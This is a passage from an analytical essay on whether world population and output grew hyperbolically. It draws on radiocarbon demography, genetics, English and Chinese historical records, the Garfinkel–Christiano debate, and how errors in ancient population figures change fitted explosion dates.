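Larger collections of dates have drawn attention to rises and falls in population. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues, 2024) used 178,833 dates from six continents, just over half of them from Europe, to cover the period from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago. On every continent, growth alternated with decline in cycles of roughly four to eight centuries. For Europe, the study checked the timing against 20 largely independent reconstructions, such as counts of settlements. The two sets of booms and busts overlapped by 76 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected for unrelated series.

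The continents' cycles also tended to coincide with one another and with changes in the sun's activity, which Wirtz and colleagues think affected climate stability. Solar activity also changes the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, so a calibration error might create a false link, but the researchers tested for this and ruled it out. If they are right, regional swings do not cancel out in the world total, and the interpolated series leave out real shocks. But the study can't show whether growth accelerated, because the researchers removed the long-run trend before comparing the cycles.

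To look for acceleration directly, Lima and colleagues smoothed each of their eight regional records over 200 years, found the date of the main upward shift, and then examined the separate waves of growth around it.

| Region | Rise begins (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) | Waves of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 | 8 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 | 10 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 | 8 |
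| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 | 9 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 | 7 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 | 5 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 | 8 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 | 5 |

The waves lasted 365 years on average. In nearly all of them, the growth rate rose with population at first, then fell. Lima and colleagues explain the rise by cooperation and invention, which improve as numbers grow, and the fall by competition for resources. They see the same mechanism in the Industrial Revolution, and they found it among foragers as well as farmers. This seems to support Kremer's theory.

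The way the waves were chosen weakens that evidence. Each wave is an unbroken period of growth, so its growth rate starts near zero, rises, and falls back to near zero while the population keeps growing. Almost any such period will show a hump when growth rate is plotted against population, whatever caused the growth. The main shifts are also less distinctive than they look, because Lima and colleagues compared a model with one break to a model with none, and data from a population growing by a fixed percentage could also favor the break. Hyperbolic growth over thousands of years would require later waves to be faster than earlier ones because the population was larger, and fitting each wave separately does not test this.

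Europe has the best evidence that a burst of growth followed the arrival of farming. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes how Stephen Shennan's team used more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates to follow populations in 12 parts of the continent. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compared the radiocarbon pattern with skeletons. A high share of young people among the dead usually means a high birth rate, and that share rose from a median of 0.16 before farming to 0.27 after it. The skeletons suggest about 720 years of growth once farming began, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the start of the rise to about 8,100 years ago and the peak to 7,500.

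Skeletons avoid the problem of farmers leaving more charcoal, but Zahid and colleagues point out that cemeteries can show that births increased without showing how much deaths increased, so they give no growth rate. Not every region was like Europe. *Estimating the prevalence of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* reports preliminary signs of declines after farming began in several separate regions, but not everywhere.

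Short bursts of fast growth are compatible with a slow long-term average. A population that grows at 0.2 percent a year for 500 years and then stands still for 2,000 has grown by an average of 0.04 percent a year. *A model of long-term population growth* lists among the field's main findings both near-exponential growth over thousands of years and recessions and oscillations over shorter periods. Max Planck Institute's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* reports that frequent downturns helped keep long-term growth constant, perhaps because people learned from them.

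### What geneticists measure

Geneticists estimate the size of past populations from how much people's DNA differs. Two people's copies of a gene descend from one ancestral copy, and they have collected mutations separately since then. In a small population, lines of descent meet sooner, so there is less time for differences to build up. For a population of constant size, the standard formula is

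share of DNA positions that differ = 4 × effective size × mutation rate per generation

The effective size is the number of breeding individuals in an idealized population, with random mating and a constant size, that would have the observed genetic diversity. It can be far below the headcount because it excludes children and old people, and it falls further when some people have many more children than others. If 1,000 women have children with only 100 men, the effective size is about 364.

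Effective size also depends heavily on the generations when a population was small. If a population has 10,000 breeding members in nine generations and 500 in the tenth, the average is 9,050 but the effective size is about 3,450. Two copies of human DNA differ at about one position in 1,000, which implies an effective size of 10,000 to 20,000 at commonly used mutation rates, even though more than 8 billion people are alive today. This estimate reflects population sizes over a long stretch of the deep past, so it does not by itself contradict Deevey's estimate of 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE.

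With more detailed DNA data, geneticists can estimate how effective population size changed over time, but the estimated sizes and dates depend on the assumed mutation rate. If the true rate is half the assumed one, every population was twice as large as estimated and every event happened twice as long ago. An expansion dated to 10,000 years ago, when farming was beginning, would then have happened 20,000 years ago, long before farming, and its growth rate would be half the estimate.

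Geneticists have disagreed about whether major population expansions began before or after farming. In 2011 Christopher Gignoux and two colleagues reported rapid expansions after the origins of agriculture, but in 2012 Hong-Xiang Zheng and three colleagues concluded that the major expansions had begun earlier. Zahid and colleagues call the genetic results on farming contradictory, although they cite Zheng's finding in support of their own. The genetic evidence is weaker than the radiocarbon evidence for estimating a scale exponent.

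### Garfinkel's reading and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel considered the archaeological series better grounded than Kremer's figures, and he concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the best-grounded data are "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth. The published graphs he examined mostly show short, steep rises in particular regions, often followed by flat or falling populations. Researchers usually link each rise to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel relied on these graphs and the papers' summary statistics and did not run his own tests on the dates.

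The bursts also matter for a comparison central to Kremer's case. If growth averaged over periods that include a burst was already about as fast as growth between 1 and 1500 CE, then growth had not clearly sped up before the modern era. The result depends on the disputed world population total for 1 CE. On the atlas's figures, population grew by 0.061 percent a year between 1 and 1500 CE, about 1.5 times Zahid's long-run rate. But if 300 million people were alive in 1 CE, as some of the scholars Durand cites thought, the rate was 0.023 percent, well below Zahid's.

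Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years CE are too noisy to use, but he did not accept the archaeological argument. He expected that, after a close look, he would not trust radiocarbon dates to track changes in growth among people who were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the dates are close to useless for this question.

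This objection is strongest at the start of farming, where many of Garfinkel's bursts occur. Skeletons give some independent support for the European burst. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* tries to address the objection by separating the foragers' dates from the farmers' in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. A switch to farming can't explain Lima and colleagues' waves in Australia. But hunting and food preparation changed there about 4,200 years ago, just as the rise began, so the amount of datable waste per person may have changed too.

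Christiano's other objection would apply even if the dates were perfect. A population's growth rate can tend to rise with its size while random shocks still make its growth irregular. He tried several models of this kind and found that individual runs looked much like the archaeological graphs. One exponential curve before a burst of growth and another after it will fit these runs well, even though nothing in the model changed when the burst began. He also noticed that the supposed turning points differed from one series to the next, and asked whether "intensive agriculture" had a definition apart from the date when growth took off. Garfinkel said he did not know.

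So a burst in one region is poor evidence against random accelerating growth. A better test would compare many bursts to see whether growth rates rise with population. Garfinkel had said that a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz, his collaborator on the project, would probably supersede his own. Lintz later posted a master's thesis that used radiocarbon data to test Kremer's claim, and he found no sign that larger populations grew faster. Populations jumped a few times and stagnated for long periods, with no clear overall pattern until the last few centuries. China's population stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. But Lintz warned that he had rushed the thesis because of illness and part-time work, and that it contained minor errors. He does not seem to have posted a revised version.

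Newer studies use better statistics but often assume the shape of population growth instead of testing it. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (November 2026), which covers northern South America, fits one constant growth rate before an unknown date and another after it. It rules out negative rates in advance and uses 0.04 percent, a figure from Zahid and colleagues, as the prior expectation for both rates. Even if the population had accelerated gradually, the model would show two steady rates with a jump between them.

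## What the long written records of England and China show

Historians of some countries have written records for the centuries just before the Industrial Revolution. English estates left farm accounts from the thirteenth century onward, and Chinese governments left population totals from as early as 2 CE. Historians can use these records to look for a speed-up in growth without first guessing the world's population.

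### Rebuilding English output

The managers of large medieval English estates recorded each year what the lord's own farm sowed, harvested and sold, and how many animals it kept. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues used such accounts to estimate the country's output product by product. For grain, they multiplied the yield per acre by the acres sown, subtracted what farmers kept for seed and fodder, and valued the rest at market prices. For later centuries, they used lists of the goods that farmers left at death. For industry and services, which have no comparable accounts, they combined indicators such as metal production, cloth exports and the size of towns.

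Peasants worked most of the land and kept few accounts, so the method assumes that their farms were much like the lords' farms. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also points out that the book has no population estimate between 1450 and 1522.

The book shows slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270. This supports an early speed-up less than it seems to, because much of the increase came while the population was shrinking. Broadberry reports in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that income per person rose in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, both times with a falling population, and stayed on a plateau in between. The hyperbola describes total output, and England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, so income per person would have had to double just to keep total output level.

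### When English productivity began to grow

Bouscasse and colleagues looked at productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given amounts of land, labor and equipment. Their method needs only wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. With land fixed, as in Kremer's model, wages fall as the workforce grows:

wage = constant × productivity × workers^(−α)

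If productivity stays the same, wages and population should move along a single curve. If wages rise above the curve's level for the current population, productivity must have risen.

They estimated α from the Black Death because wages did not cause the deaths. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They found an α of 0.70, which means that halving the workforce raises wages by about 62 percent.

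Gregory Clark's estimates of England's population before 1540 rest partly on assumptions about productivity. To avoid circular reasoning, Bouscasse and colleagues instead used an earlier step in his work, a trend drawn from the records of individual villages and manors.

By the 1630s, England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in the 1300s, so this equation implies that total output was almost exactly the same too. From then on, wages and population both rose. The table gives the estimated productivity growth in three versions of the model, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

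| Version of the model | Before 1600, % per decade | 1600 to about 1810, % per decade | After about 1810, % per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Land becomes less important after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, because steam power let people get energy from coal instead of from food, fodder and firewood, all of which need land. England and Wales used about 169 petajoules of energy in 1700 and 1,835 in 1850, and nearly all of the increase was coal. In this version, much of the Industrial Revolution's output growth came from land becoming less of a constraint, and productivity growth sped up far less than in the simpler versions.

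English growth did speed up before the Industrial Revolution, by this estimate about two centuries before. But the date of 1600 is less certain than it appears in the table. The model allows growth to change only twice, once at a fixed date of 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800, so a slow, continuous acceleration would appear as a flat stretch followed by a step. In the simplest version, the probability that the first change came before 1640 is only 59 percent, though the fuller versions also support 1600. When the following period is divided more finely, productivity growth rises from 3.2 percent per decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2 percent in 1640–1680 and 4.5 percent in 1680–1810, which looks more like a gradual rise than a single jump.

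An estimate of zero also does not rule out very slow growth. In Kremer's figures, world population grows by 0.6 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500. Sustaining that would require productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade (0.6 percent multiplied by α), which is well within the range for England before 1600. Growth at that rate would have raised productivity by only 15 percent in 350 years.

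A hyperbola is more restrictive, because it ties early growth to later growth. In the atlas's figures, world population averaged roughly 400 million between 1250 and 1600 and 660 million between 1600 and 1800. If productivity growth is proportional to population, as in Kremer's model, and was 2 percent per decade in the later period, it should have been about 1.2 percent per decade in the earlier one. With Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55, it should have been 1.5 percent. Both predictions are slightly above the preferred version's range. If later growth was only 1 percent per decade, the bottom of its range, the predictions fall to 0.6 and 0.8 percent, which fit the earlier estimates. The English evidence therefore counts slightly against a smooth hyperbola.

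Even for England, specialists disagree about how productivity changed over time. Clark's productivity series, which he built from wages, rents and returns on capital, is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the difference to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. Their estimates also depend on how they treat working days. In one recent series, the number of days each person worked drops sharply after the Black Death and later rises far above its old level, but other historians find much smaller changes. Including that series raises the growth estimates after 1600 by about one percentage point per decade but does not change the date when growth begins.

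Economy-wide figures may also hide earlier progress. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, notes in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that even a large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

Bouscasse and colleagues also find that English incomes returned only very slowly to the fixed level that Kremer's Malthusian argument assumes. A doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took 115 to 356 years to recover half its losses. Under those conditions, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade would eventually double wages and keep them at that level for as long as the growth lasted. A society could stay well above subsistence for centuries, as some estimates suggest Song China did.

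### What Chinese officials counted

China's population totals cover far more time than England's, but what officials counted changed from dynasty to dynasty. These are some of the best-known totals:

| Year | Dynasty | Households (millions) | People recorded (millions) | People per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Han | 12.2 | 59.6 | 4.9 |
| 755 | Tang | 8.9 | 52.9 | 5.9 |
| 764 | Tang | 2.9 | 16.9 | 5.8 |
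| 1110 | Song | 20.9 | 46.7 | 2.2 |
| 1393 | Ming | 10.7 | 60.5 | 5.7 |
| 1578 | Ming | 10.6 | 60.7 | 5.7 |
| 1741 | Qing | – | 143 | – |
| 1850 | Qing | – | 430 | – |

The Han count lists people as well as households, and its average of just under five people per household is plausible. The Song average of 2.2 is implausibly low. Most historians think Song officials counted only males when they recorded the number of people, so they ignore that number and multiply the number of households by about five, which gives 104 million people.

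The Ming count of 1393 was thorough, but later officials often copied old totals forward, so the figure for 1578 is almost identical, although historians believe the population had grown a great deal. Early Qing officials reported *ding*, in theory men aged 16 to 60 but in practice units of tax. The government froze the total tax on *ding* in 1712, which gave families less reason to hide people, and from 1741 it collected totals for the whole population. These were still incomplete, and after the emperor demanded better returns in 1775, the total jumped from 221 to 265 million in one year.

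No population grows by a fifth in a year, so that jump certainly came from better counting. Sudden falls are harder to interpret, because wars kill people and also destroy registers. Between 755 and 764, during the An Lushan rebellion, the registered Tang population fell by 36 million, or two thirds. The average registered household stayed almost the same size, which would be odd if two thirds of the people had died, since famine and massacre break families up. A more plausible explanation is that whole districts had stopped reporting, as the dynasty had lost control of many provinces. A great many people must have died too, but the registers don't show how many.

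The fall between 1110 and 1393 is more likely to be real. Both counts were fairly good, and the Mongol conquest and epidemics came between them. The estimated size of the fall still depends on how many people are assumed per Song household. Assuming four gives a fall of 28 percent, and assuming six gives 52 percent. Because the Song ruled less territory than the Ming, the true fall was probably larger than either estimate.

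A compiler who wants a continuous series has to choose which counts to believe. Durand based his series on about two dozen counts. Leaving out totals that seem to result from failed registration is sensible, but it can also remove real disasters and make growth look steadier than it was.

### Chinese income since the Song

National accounts for China begin in about 980. In *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li find that output per person fluctuated at a high level under the Northern Song and the Ming, then declined under the Qing. Batson (2017), in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*, quotes an earlier summary of their results, in which China was richer than Britain around 1090 but Britain had caught up by 1400. Italy had already overtaken China by 1300.

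The economic historian Peter Solar criticized their treatment of government spending and proposed a different chronology. In a reply, also titled *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, they replaced the assumptions he had questioned with data and reported the same main findings, that China's richest region kept pace with Europe's until the eighteenth century and that the gap opened around 1700. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, trace the European side of the gap back to the fourteenth century and treat north-west Europe's rise after 1700 as a continuation of that earlier development. This is hard to reconcile with growth starting afresh in 1600, although income per person and productivity can move differently.

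The newer and much longer series in *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) puts income per person at $380 in 220 BCE, $1,430 in 1000 CE and about $550 in the early twentieth century, in 1990 international dollars. China had a little over a fifth of the world's people in 1000, so replacing Maddison's $450 for China with $1,430 would raise his world average for that year from $453 to about $670. That is more than the $625 Roodman used for 1500. The 1500 figure would also need revising, but most of the rise in world income per person between 1000 and 1500 in Roodman's data could disappear.

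On the new series, growth in China's total output did not speed up over the long run. From 220 BCE to 1000, income per person rose by about 0.11 percent a year, and any population growth made total output grow faster than that. From 1000 to the early twentieth century, population rose from perhaps 60 million to about 430 million while income per person fell by more than 60 percent. Total output therefore grew by about 0.11 percent a year, or less if the population in 1000 was higher.

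Within the second period, however, population growth clearly accelerated. Recorded population grew by 0.64 percent a year between 1776, after the count improved, and 1850, and China had no modern industry yet. If total size is what counts, this was an acceleration, even though the average person was getting poorer.

### Garfinkel and Christiano on the Chinese series

Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed about what that surge means. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Garfinkel said that regional populations go through surges and contractions. In the atlas, for example, China's population doubles between 1000 and 1200, long before the Qing surge. Garfinkel attributed much of the later surge to wider markets and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. The surge brought little new technology. In one set of estimates Garfinkel cited, Chinese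 industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. On this view, the surge was a one-off and would have ended as earlier ones had. Garfinkel allowed, though, that the arrival of the new crops could count as a result of technological progress, since ships had carried them.

Christiano thought the Chinese series was the only one in the essay that could be expected to provide evidence by itself, but did not think it counted against acceleration. He expected a model like Roodman's to fit better than separate exponential curves, and with fewer adjustable numbers, if growth was averaged over long periods and noise was reasonably allowed for. He did not report a fit. After reading Garfinkel's account of the Qing economy, he agreed that the very fast growth sounded like a blip, but still thought China would quite likely have been innovating rapidly again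 within 500 years.

The Chinese registers show why both readings persist. Recorded population was about 60 million in both 2 CE and 1393, so growth between those dates was practically zero. From 1393 to 1850 it was 0.43 percent a year. If the dividing date is instead 1110, when the recorded population was 104 million, growth was 0.05 percent a year before it and 0.19 percent after. Growth accelerates in both cases, but the growth equation gives a scale exponent of about 6 with the 1393 division and 1.4 with the 1110 division. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the choice of date, it is weak evidence of the exponent's true value.

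The Chinese series also fits poorly with a hyperbola without noise, in which a population of 60 million should always grow at the same rate. Christiano replies that the model includes large random shocks. He guessed, without checking, that someone using Roodman's model in the year 1000 to forecast the date of the Industrial Revolution would have been uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. Because a model with that much randomness is compatible with stagnation, rapid growth or collapse in China, the Chinese record does not refute it, and a good fit to that record would be weak support.

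### From one country to the world

England had only about 1 percent of the world's people in 1300, so other places could have been growing while it stood still before 1600. England's later growth also drew on other countries. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing, overseas trade and skilled refugees from the continent among the possible causes.

Many of the Industrial Revolution's key inventions came from Britain, although China had something like 30 times as many people. Garfinkel sees this as a problem for Kremer's theory. It is evidence against any theory in which each country's growth depends on its own population, but weaker evidence against a theory of the world as a whole, in which ideas spread between countries and chance decides which places pull ahead. Christiano took the second view, treating Europe's lead over China as noise around a world trend.

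Testing that idea would require data from several large regions that developed separately. Roodman fitted the diffusion model to world totals, and to output per person in France as a stand-in for the most productive economies. Fitting it to each region separately would provide fewer independent tests than there are regions. On Maddison's figures, Europe and Asia together held about nine tenths of the world's people in 1 CE, so a series for Eurasia would nearly repeat the world series. Splitting Eurasia into countries would produce more series, but trade, conquest and disease connected those countries, so their histories were not independent trials. The regions that were isolated, such as Australia and the Americas before 1492, have no written population counts comparable to China's.

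## How an error in an old figure changes a fit

Regional records cannot replace the world totals, so forecasts of an explosion date still depend on series like Kremer's and Roodman's. How much an error changes such a forecast depends on which figure is wrong and how the researcher fits the curve.

### Fitting population to the date

Von Foerster and his coauthors fitted the size of the population directly to the date. If t_c is the explosion date, the solution of the growth equation is

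y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log y = constant − (1/B) × log(years left until the explosion)

Roodman thinks von Foerster most likely settled on a date informally and then fitted the line by least squares, which means minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data.

On a logarithmic scale, a factor-of-two error moves a data point the same distance whether the date is 10,000 BCE or 1950. If a researcher instead measured the gaps between the curve and the data in numbers of people, the early figures would barely affect the fit, because the usual estimate of the population in 10,000 BCE is less than 1 percent of the 1950 total.

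This method determines the explosion date poorly. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that many different curves fit the data almost equally well, with typical errors differing by a few percent at most. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, later dates fit recent population figures better but early ones worse, so the best compromise depends partly on the early figures. When they estimated the date as part of the fit, they got 2078.

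Least squares also treats the gaps between the estimates and the curve as independent. But a population that the Black Death pushed below the curve in 1350 would probably still be below it in 1400. Treating those two gaps as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is, which is one reason to distrust von Foerster's margin of error of five and a half years.

### Fitting growth rates to population

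Kremer avoided that problem by fitting growth rates:

growth rate = constant + K·p^B

For each of 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, he calculated the average growth rate and compared it with the population at the start of the interval. With this method, a plague counts only once, in the interval when it happened, because the next interval starts from the reduced population.

An error in one figure, however, affects two growth rates. If the figure is too low, growth before that date looks too slow and growth after it looks too fast. The size of the effect depends on the length of the interval:

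change in growth rate = log(factor by which the figure is wrong) / years in the interval

Suppose the population in 25,000 BCE was really twice Deevey's estimate. The correction would add only 0.00025 percentage points to annual growth over the 275,000 years since the previous figure. A 10 percent error in the figure for 1650 would change annual growth between 1600 and 1650 by 0.19 points, more than 700 times as much.

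Kremer used this point to defend the prehistoric data. The early growth rates may be wrong by a large proportion, but they are so close to zero that the errors are tiny in percentage points, which are what a regression uses. He also tested whether the early data lay further from the fitted line, after adjusting for the length of the intervals, and found little sign that they did. That test is less reassuring, because figures that a compiler drew along an assumed curve would also lie close to a line.

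His other defense is that random errors would hide acceleration. If a compiler's figure for some date is too low, growth after that date looks faster than it was. The regression then pairs a low population with fast growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Random errors therefore pull the estimated effect of population toward zero.

Kremer was more concerned that the compilers had a growth model in mind. He judged that McEvedy and Jones's model differed from his own, since they described population as rising after a major invention and then leveling off. That fairly describes much of the atlas, but not its figure for 1 CE, which they preferred partly because it fitted a rising curve.

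The estimates of B vary a good deal even when the ancient figures stay the same:

| How Kremer treated the intervals | Growth up to 1990 | Leaving out growth after 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals count for more | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| All intervals count equally | 1.43 | 0.91 |

The standard errors, which measure how far each estimate might be off by chance, are only 0.08 to 0.12. Leaving out two decades of recent growth changes B by 0.19 in the first row and 0.52 in the second. Kremer warned readers to take the estimates "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of values fitted almost equally well.

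The spacing of the dates also affects the estimate. In a simpler version, with B fixed at 1, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher. When Kremer used only evenly spaced dates, about 200 years apart and starting in 200 BCE, that figure rose to 1.11 points. He had expected an increase, because in his theory growth speeds up during an interval, while the regression uses only the population at its start. The starting population understates the typical population during the interval, and does so more when the interval is longer.

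### Adding random shocks at every moment

Roodman objected that a regression like this does not model chance consistently. If a society makes an important invention in the first decade of a 500-year interval, its economy becomes larger. In this theory a larger economy grows faster, so the invention speeds up growth for the next 490 years. The regression leaves out that process and adds one random error to the average growth rate for the whole interval.

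The diffusion model lets each shock affect everything that follows:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The part with s is the growth equation from before. The constant δ is a steady percentage gain or loss, which is a loss of about 0.003 percent a year in the preferred fit. The last part is the random shock, where dW is a tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks.

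Given output at one date, the model assigns a probability to every possible output at the next. Roodman chose the constants that make the whole recorded sequence as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. The shock term has the form it does because that makes the equation solvable, and Roodman warns that the model's estimate of how random economic history has been could be wrong as a result.

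In this model, measurement error appears as random variation in growth. If the figure for one date is too low, growth seems unusually slow in the centuries before it and unusually fast in the centuries after. A higher estimate of σ can account for part of the error, so the estimate of B changes less.

Roodman also gave the older figures less weight, using HYDE's error bands:

weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

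Here h is the width of the band as a fraction of the estimate. In 10,000 BCE h is 1, so the weight is a third. The weight is 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost 1 for recent decades. The reasoning behind the formula assumes that errors at neighboring dates are independent, which isn't true where a compiler worked out one figure from the next.

To compare this method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the diffusion model, each with a starting output of $1.6 billion and a true B of 0.552. Each history ran until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. Roodman then took 36 observations from each, with the same relative spacing as the real data, and estimated B with both methods.

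| Method | Average error in B | Typical spread of the estimates (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression like Kremer's | 0.019 too high | 0.136 |
| Diffusion model | almost none | 0.05 |

Both methods are right on average, but the regression's estimates vary almost three times as much. Roodman points out that the diffusion model is bound in theory to do better here, because it generated the simulated histories. The simulation still shows how large the advantage is.

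However, every observation in the invented histories is the exact output at that date, with no measurement error, so the spread of 0.05 reflects only chance in how history unfolds. The real fit's standard error is also 0.05. Apart from the lower weights, it makes no allowance for bad data, so it should not be read as a margin that covers errors in the atlas.

Roodman also fitted the diffusion model to population and got 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman's series covers a different period, 10,000 BCE to 2019, but the two series share nearly all their figures up to 1400. The choice of method and period therefore matters at least as much as most disputes about the size of ancient populations.

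### The population of 1 CE

A small example shows which old figures matter most. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. The average growth rates are

log(168/4) / 10,000 = 0.037 percent a year before 1 CE

log(438/168) / 1,499 = 0.064 percent a year after it

So growth sped up by about 70 percent. The next table keeps the first and last figures and changes only the middle one. Its final column gives the value of B for the hyperbola that passes through all three points.

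| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million (Roodman) | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.22 |
| 231 million (Maddison) | 0.041% | 0.043% | 0.02 |
| 237 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.025% | −0.25 |

If the true population was 237 million, about 40 percent higher than the atlas's estimate, the two rates are equal, growth is exponential, and the acceleration before 1500 disappears. Johansen and Sornette give a figure of 300 million for the world 2,000 years ago. With that figure, growth slows down, B is negative, and the curve never explodes.

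Maddison's own total for 1 CE is only 6 million below that point. Roodman's series uses the atlas's figure for 1 CE and Maddison's for 1500. The atlas's figures give growth of 0.061 percent a year between those dates, and Maddison's give 0.043 percent. Roodman's series shows faster growth than either source because it combines the lower estimate for 1 CE with the higher one for 1500.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano estimated that an error of a factor of 1.5 would upset the comparison, close to the 1.4 calculated here. He found it very plausible that the real error is a factor of two or more, which would rule out any conclusion about growth rates before and after 1 CE. Published estimates for that year differ by more than a factor of two, so his caution is reasonable.

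The figure for 10,000 BCE is much more uncertain than the one for 1 CE, but it matters less here. Changing it alone would remove the acceleration only if it fell to about 280,000 people, one fourteenth of the usual estimate. Doubling the usual estimate to 8 million strengthens the acceleration, because it lowers growth before 1 CE to 0.030 percent a year. An error in the 1 CE figure matters more because the interval after it is shorter. It changes the growth rate over those 1,499 years almost seven times as much as the rate over the previous 10,000.

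The result also depends on where the second period ends. This table uses Roodman's population figures throughout:

| End of second period | Growth per year since 1 CE | Population in 1 CE that would remove the acceleration | Increase over 168 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.046% | 181 million | 8% |
| 1500 | 0.064% | 237 million | 41% |
| 1600 | 0.075% | 282 million | 68% |
| 1700 | 0.075% | 291 million | 73% |
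| 1820 | 0.100% | 443 million | 163% |

Kremer compared growth before 1 CE with growth from 1 CE to 1600, and found rates of 0.037 and 0.073 percent a year. He offered this as evidence that growth had begun to speed up before the Industrial Revolution. Overturning that result takes a larger error in the 1 CE figure than overturning the result for 1500, but some published estimates for 1 CE are high enough to do it. None is high enough to remove the acceleration if the second period runs to 1820, when Britain was already industrializing.

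A full fit uses many more dates than three. In Roodman's series, the figures on either side of 1 CE are 150 million in 200 BCE and 190 million in 200 CE. If a researcher raised only the figure for 1 CE, to 237 million, the series would show population growing by 0.23 percent a year for two centuries and then shrinking by 0.11 percent a year for the next two. A regression would treat most of that rise and fall as noise. If historians decided that the atlas had undercounted Asia, they would raise the neighboring figures too, and that would affect the fit more.

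Even so, the fitted B can stay positive without the ancient acceleration. A hyperbola through the population figures for 10,000 BCE, 1500 and 1900, with no figure for 1 CE, has a B of 0.59. B is clearly positive because average growth rose from 0.041 percent a year before 1500 to 0.32 percent between 1500 and 1900. Christiano similarly concluded that losing the noisy data for 1 to 1500 removes only one of several data points in favor of continuous acceleration.

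But that hyperbola implies a population of only 69 million in 1 CE, less than half the atlas's already low estimate. Raising the estimate for 1 CE makes the mismatch worse. If the population was 237 million, it grew at a constant rate for 11,500 years and then nearly eight times as fast, which looks more like a jump than a smooth curve. An error in this one figure can therefore greatly change the case for hyperbolic growth while hardly changing B, which a forecaster needs to estimate the explosion date.

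### Working out the years left

On a hyperbola without shocks, the years left until the explosion are 1 / (B × current growth rate), so at a given growth rate, halving B doubles the wait. Curves through similar data can therefore have very different explosion dates. Von Foerster's curve has a B of about 1, and the 2078 curve from Johansen and Sornette has a B of about 0.53. Both imply that population was growing by roughly 1.5 percent a year in 1960, but from that year the first curve takes 66 years to explode and the second takes 118.

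Roodman's preferred fit has an s of 0.000147, with GWP in billions of dollars. It therefore implies growth of 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 7.1 percent in 2019 and an explosion about 25 years later, in 2044. The model's median explosion date is three years later, in 2047, mostly because of the random shocks. A 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves an economy 1 percent smaller, so the median path falls slightly behind the path without shocks.

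The next table compares the wait at that fitted rate with the waits at 2.9 percent, the actual rate in 2019, and 3.7 percent, the average from 2000 to 2019.

| B | Years left at 7.1% growth | Years left at 3.7% growth | Years left at 2.9% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 28 | 55 | 70 |
| 0.55 | 25 | 49 | 62 |
| 0.62 | 23 | 44 | 56 |

The top and bottom values of B come from a test in which Roodman lowered and then raised all the output figures, changing the oldest ones most. The raised figures are 2.7 times the original estimate for 10,000 BCE and 2.1 times for 1 CE. Revisions that large change the wait by only 14 years at 2.9 percent growth and by 6 years at 7.1 percent. Switching from the fitted growth rate to the actual one changes the wait by 37 years.

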